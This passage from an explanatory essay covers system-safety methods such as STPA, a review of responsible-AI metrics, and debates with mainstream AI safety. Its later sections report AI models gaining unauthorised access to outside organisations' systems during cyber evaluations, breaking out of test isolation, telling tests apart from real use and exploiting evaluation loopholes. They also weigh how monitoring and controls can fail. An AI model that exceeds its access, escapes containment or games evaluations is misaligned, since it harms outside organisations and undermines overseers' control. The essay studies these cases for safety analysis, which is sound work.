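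Leveson also objects to leaving safety until a design is nearly finished. By then changes are so expensive that engineers are pressured not to find serious problems, and they end up trying to show that the system is safe. Leveson cites a British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, after a safety review that focused on showing it was safe instead of looking for unsafe features.

Estimates given as bands are still uncertain. If assessors know likelihood and severity only to within a factor of ten each, their product is uncertain by a factor of 100, and many risks will be impossible to rank. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise AI companies' safety policies for sorting risks into coarse categories. Their own bands are also coarse, although assessors at least have to defend a number.

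Estimates seem most useful where there are data, as there could be for the sepsis alarm after enough time in shadow mode. For a kind of harm that has never happened, the written reasoning is probably more useful than the band. Someone has to think of a danger before anyone can estimate it, and STPA is designed to help with that first step. It is uncertain how much better STPA does this than older methods. The handbook claimed in 2018 that STPA had outperformed them every time, but Leveson now writes more cautiously that scientific comparisons are only beginning.

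### What researchers measure

People who want to know whether a safeguard is working need something to measure. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed the measures that computing researchers had proposed for eleven ethical principles, such as fairness and privacy. They searched for papers from January 2017 to August 2023, added others from reference lists and experts' suggestions, and screened 1,618. The 257 papers they kept contained 791 measures.

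They sorted these using terms from system safety. An attribute is an observable property, and a criterion is the limit it should stay within. Crossing that limit can signal a hazard. For a program that approves loans, the attribute might be the approval rate for each group of applicants. A common criterion is that the disadvantaged group's rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. If the rates were 30% and 50%, the ratio would be 60% and the program would fail to meet the criterion. The hazard is that the program systematically approves fewer loans for one group, and the harm is what happens to the people it turns down.

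About 90% of the measures concerned four principles: fairness (46.4%), transparency (21.1%), privacy (14.2%) and trust (10.6%). Dignity, sustainability and responsibility were among the seven that shared the rest. The parts of the system also received unequal attention:

| Part of the system | Share of the 791 measures |
|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% |
| Output | 42.6% |
| Users' interaction with the output | 25.4% |
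| Data or other input | 16.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some measures cover several parts. Very few cover a whole system, and most of those are about sustainability, such as total energy use.

Only 26.9% of the measures had a stated criterion, and some criteria were too vague to apply, such as that a good explanation should be sparse. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. None of the papers discussed how to use its measures for long-term monitoring, although a few tracked energy use or emissions over time. None of the measures covered technology-facilitated violence, such as a former partner using an app to interfere with someone's car.

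This is the broadest evidence in Rismani's work that people who study responsible AI tend to check parts rather than systems. It covers only published research, though, and companies may measure other things in private. The team also included only papers that proposed a measure. They would have excluded a study of how being refused a loan affected borrowers unless it also proposed one, and researchers in medicine or sociology may have done such work. The review therefore shows a missing link between measurements and harm in the computing literature, but the gap may be smaller in other fields.

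Measuring one part is still necessary. No hospital should use the sepsis alarm without knowing its accuracy, which is a measure of output. Linking that accuracy to harm would take a further study comparing how quickly infants received treatment, and how they fared, with and without the alarm. The developers cannot do this in shadow mode, because doctors do not respond to the predictions.

The figures for types of harm are less certain than those for parts of the system, because the team often had to judge which harm a measure was about. Two researchers coded the first 100 measures independently and then worked together on the rest, with Rismani coding most of those. Using the five categories of the 2022 harm taxonomy, they assigned 83.2% of the transparency measures to societal harm. Another team might have counted an unexplained loan refusal as an allocative harm instead. Google funded the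 study, and two of the five authors worked there.

The search ended about nine months after the release of ChatGPT, so it missed most later research on testing general-purpose models. The review mainly covers systems built for a particular application. Rismani and colleagues expect general-purpose models to be harder to assess, partly because several organisations may each supply part of a product. The percentages are not a reliable description of practice in 2026. The team has published the full dataset with an interactive chart, so other researchers could add newer papers and see whether the proportions have changed.

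## 2022 to 2026: agreement and dispute with mainstream AI safety

Mainstream AI safety is the research and policy field focused on severe risks from advanced AI, such as people losing control of it. Its chief concern is general-purpose models, which Rismani's methods handle least well. Much of its work goes into evaluating models and into alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and follow the values its developers or users intend. Rismani has worked with this field and with some of its critics.

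### Working with the field

An early version of the interview study with 30 practitioners appeared at a workshop at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. In it, Rismani and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to strengthen existing safety frameworks and find out how well they work.

The following year Rismani was one of 22 authors of a paper much closer to the field's usual worries. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) reject the view that developers fully control what their software does. They name four characteristics that give a system more agency, especially in combination:

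- Underspecification: people give the system a goal without spelling out how to reach it.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if someone had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: its decisions build on one another, or it predicts far ahead.

Chan and colleagues use a literature review to illustrate differences in agency. Someone using a search engine picks the papers, reads them and writes the summary. A more agentic program needs only the topic, and its user no longer decides which papers are relevant. A factory robot can run for a long time without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't count it as an agent because its actions affect only the product it is making.

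They insist that none of this moves responsibility from people to machines, just as an employer can still be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm. The paper credits other authors with the main work on its framing and writing, so it is better evidence of what Rismani was willing to sign than of Rismani's own ideas.

In November 2023 Rismani gave a talk on STPA at a Stanford workshop that brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability. According to Valenzuela and Harding's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), Rismani recommended the method for working out which risks matter, and said that analysts could repeat it as a model's capabilities changed. When the audience asked about deliberate harm, Rismani answered that a security framework usually suits such cases better, though STPA can treat them to some extent as control failures.

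The discussion also showed that STPA assumes people have some control over the system and already know which losses they care about. Both assumptions are doubtful for a chatbot that accepts almost any input and can produce almost any output.

Rismani's most prominent role in the field is as a writer of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a report for governments that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The report lists Rismani first among four "core writers", who rank below the lead writers and chapter leads. Dobbe and Moon were informal reviewers. The report's table of risk analysis methods includes STPA, alongside probabilistic risk assessment and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

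That entry can't be credited to Rismani, because the contributor list does not show who wrote what and, according to a disclaimer, the text need not reflect any individual writer's views. The 2026 edition also dropped bias, privacy and environmental impact, which the previous year's had covered, to focus on risks from the most capable models. Much of Rismani's research is about these subjects.

### Critics from the same tradition

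Dobbe (2025) had replied to the first edition about a week after it came out, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. Dobbe welcomes the report's mention of system safety but objects to its definitions. The report defined an AI system as models plus components such as filters and a user interface, which leaves out the user. It defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, which Dobbe considers a definition of reliability.

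Reliability is neither enough for safety nor always necessary. Face recognition that works perfectly can help someone persecute a minority. A wrong weather forecast rarely causes a plane crash, because pilots have live measurements and are trained for sudden changes. Making a model's outputs more reliable may well help, but that alone doesn't show that the people around the model are safer.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. One reason is that nobody can call a model safe without saying what it is for, which is true of any component, including a brake pad. The other reason, which Dobbe had already raised in 2022, is that people cannot say what such flexible models must never do. This claim is stronger but less certain. Operating systems are general-purpose too, and hospitals run equipment on them after checking that equipment for a particular job. Dobbe also softens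 the claim, writing that such systems are fundamentally unsafe only "in some ways", and advises using simpler models where safety is critical. That is good advice for a sepsis alarm, but it leaves open what to do about the general-purpose models already in wide use.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) are harsher in *Unsafe at any AUC*, whose title refers to a common score for a model's performance and to Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars. They reject questions about risk "from AI" or from hypothetical future inventions, especially when those questions distract from how harm arises in real systems. Instead, they draw six lessons from past disasters, including that organisations suppress bad news.

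Their example is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test showing that a rise in interest rates would badly hurt its bond holdings. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and it collapsed after depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

The case supports their point that a test is useless if nobody has to act on the result. But it fits poorly with some of their other views. The stress test had worked, much as a good model evaluation might, and it gave a warning about something that had not happened yet, as mainstream AI safety researchers try to do.

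Kroll and colleagues also dispute how well safeguards work together. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) recommends layers of protection and illustrates them with slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Kroll and colleagues call this model outdated because it assumes that failures are random. In an invented example, three safeguards each miss one harmful request in ten. If they fail independently, one harmful request in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all depend on the same mistaken idea of what a harmful request looks like, as many as one in ten could get through.

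Rismani belonged to the writing group for that update. Kroll and colleagues cite the update among the technical approaches they criticise, and cite Rismani's studies among the research they want more of. Smart and Kroll have both written with Rismani, but Rismani may not share their conclusions. Kroll and colleagues also ask whether STAMP, their own remedy, will work for systems whose behaviour developers specify largely through examples, and worry that people will take a completed analysis as proof of safety.

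### When the model itself is the hazard

Many mainstream researchers would answer that some dangers come from the model itself. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the usual argument. As AI systems become more capable, they become better at pursuing long-term goals without supervision. Training can give them goals nobody intended, because developers reward the wrong thing or a goal learned in training carries over badly to new situations. Many different goals give a system a reason to gather resources, which could bring it into conflict with people.

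Organisational controls may not contain an AI model because, unlike a train door, the model might learn how its controller works. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In STPA's terms, the feedback becomes unreliable because the controlled process affects what its controllers see, so a control structure could include every control and feedback link and still fail.

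This argument is compatible with system safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety arguments with established engineering practice, treats a wrongly specified goal as a well-established hazard. Kroll and colleagues explain that in STAMP, the best response to a hazard is to redesign the system so that the hazard cannot arise, and adding controls is the second choice. So if developers could reliably give a model the right goals, system safety would favour doing that over monitoring a badly aligned model.

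Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count as AI safety any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is bias or a catastrophe. They object to defining the field by safety engineering because limiting it to engineering methods would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power. They add that harm from autonomous, agentic AI has no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

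That last claim is only partly right. Safety engineers have long dealt with human operators, who make plans, take shortcuts and sometimes hide mistakes. But AI systems can run as thousands of copies, and engineers understand neural networks less well than they understand human operators. On the definition of AI safety, Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite two of Rismani's papers among those linking the field to safety engineering. They distinguish the view that safety engineering should define the field from the milder view that AI developers should learn from it. Rismani's studies depend only on the milder view.

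In the PHASE paper, Rismani and colleagues cite work suggesting that agentic systems will be inherently dangerous because nobody has meaningful ways to control them or fully understand their process models. They admit that none of their three cases involved agentic AI, but argue that the cases showed PHASE can map where people and technical systems have control and where they do not.

The insulin software has some agency by the standards of the 2023 paper, because it learns how to pursue a goal and acts without the patient's approval. But it can only choose a dose, whereas an AI agent with a computer has far more options. A map of missing controls could lead a company to restrict such an agent or not release it, though the map does not supply those controls. It will also be misleading if the agent can get round a control that appears adequate on the map.

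### The incidents of 2026

Both sides can find support in a series of accidents in the summer of 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) revealed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. A fourth case emerged later. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. As is standard in these tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

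In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

An STPA of these incidents could start with an outside organisation losing control of its own systems as the loss. The hazard would be that a model without its safeguards can reach real computers. The illustrative analysis below comes from neither Anthropic nor Rismani. Its first two loss scenarios are conjecture, and the third follows Anthropic's finding.

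| Controller | Unsafe control action | Possible loss scenario | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing team | Starts a test while the environment is connected to the internet | The team relies on a description of the environment and does not check it | Check the isolation before every run |
| Testing team | Does not stop the test when the model reaches a real system | Nobody gets an alert while the test is running | Stop the run automatically at any outside connection |
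| Model | Continues when there is evidence that the target is real | Its process model still has the target as simulated | Stop and ask when evidence contradicts the instructions |

The third row resembles the Mars lander's mistaken process model. But the lander's program received a false signal and had no instruction to check it, while the Claude models had evidence against what the testers had told them and gave it too little weight. Correct network settings would have prevented all four incidents, and better judgement by the models probably would have too.

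Two other incidents that summer are harder to blame on a wrong setting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it access, so checking for accidental connections would not have helped. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment despite the control meant to isolate them.

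The OpenAI case supports the mainstream argument better than the misconfigured tests do, because a diagram of the controls would have shown the isolation in place. An analyst writing loss scenarios could still have found the danger by asking how a model might get past the isolation.

The Anthropic cases also point to weak feedback. Anthropic found the first three by reviewing transcripts after the tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its automated search of 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth, and it then widened the search to 481 million and found no more cases. Searching transcripts afterwards can show a company what happened, but it is too late to stop a test that has gone wrong. A better-aligned model would have made the weak feedback less dangerous but would not have fixed it.

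None of the four Anthropic cases tests the worst possibility, a model that deliberately hides what it is doing from the people in charge. Such a model would try not to leave the plain evidence that a reckless one may leave in its transcripts.

### What laboratories have borrowed

In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that, after these incidents, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, restricting network access and permissions, and pausing its largest planned training run of one kind.

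Laboratories have also borrowed the safety case from safety engineering. A safety case is a developer's argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' safety frameworks commonly call for a safety case, or for an analysis of the remaining risk, once safeguards are in place. Stating the use partly meets Dobbe's demand for a context, because a model that is acceptable in a sealed research environment may not be acceptable on employees' computers.

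A system safety analyst would still want to know which losses each safety case covers and who chose them. Safety engineers normally define the system's boundaries and hazards before arguing that it is safe, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* asks who should decide which hazards to include if regulators are to evaluate safety cases. Bengio and colleagues found that most AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, with less emphasis on harms such as sexual images made without consent. A safety case could therefore be convincing about cyberattacks without covering such images.

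OpenAI paused after a model had already reached outside systems, which raises a question about feedback. The analyst would ask what signal prompts an order to stop, who may give that order, and whether that person would face trouble for mistakenly stopping an expensive training run.

Someone also has to be able to reject a safety case. Leveson criticized the Nimrod aircraft's safety case because it was written to show that the aircraft was safe, and the same criticism could apply to any company that writes its own. Kroll and colleagues recommend appointing critics, but warn that a critic without independence, information or influence may only give the appearance of scrutiny. They describe a better arrangement, which large internet companies already use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept, and if a service exceeds that limit, the accepted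 response is to delay new features. Managers can still overrule the delay, but doing so has drawbacks. An AI company could set a similar rule for delaying a model.

Such a rule helps only if the company keeps to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some AI companies have revised their safety frameworks when models crossed earlier risk thresholds or new regulations took effect. Such revisions can be justified, since early thresholds were partly guesses, but Silicon Valley Bank also changed its assumptions after a bad result. To tell a justified revision from one like the bank's, an auditor would need to see who approved the change and on what evidence. Audits of whole systems and organisations are still uncommon in AI.
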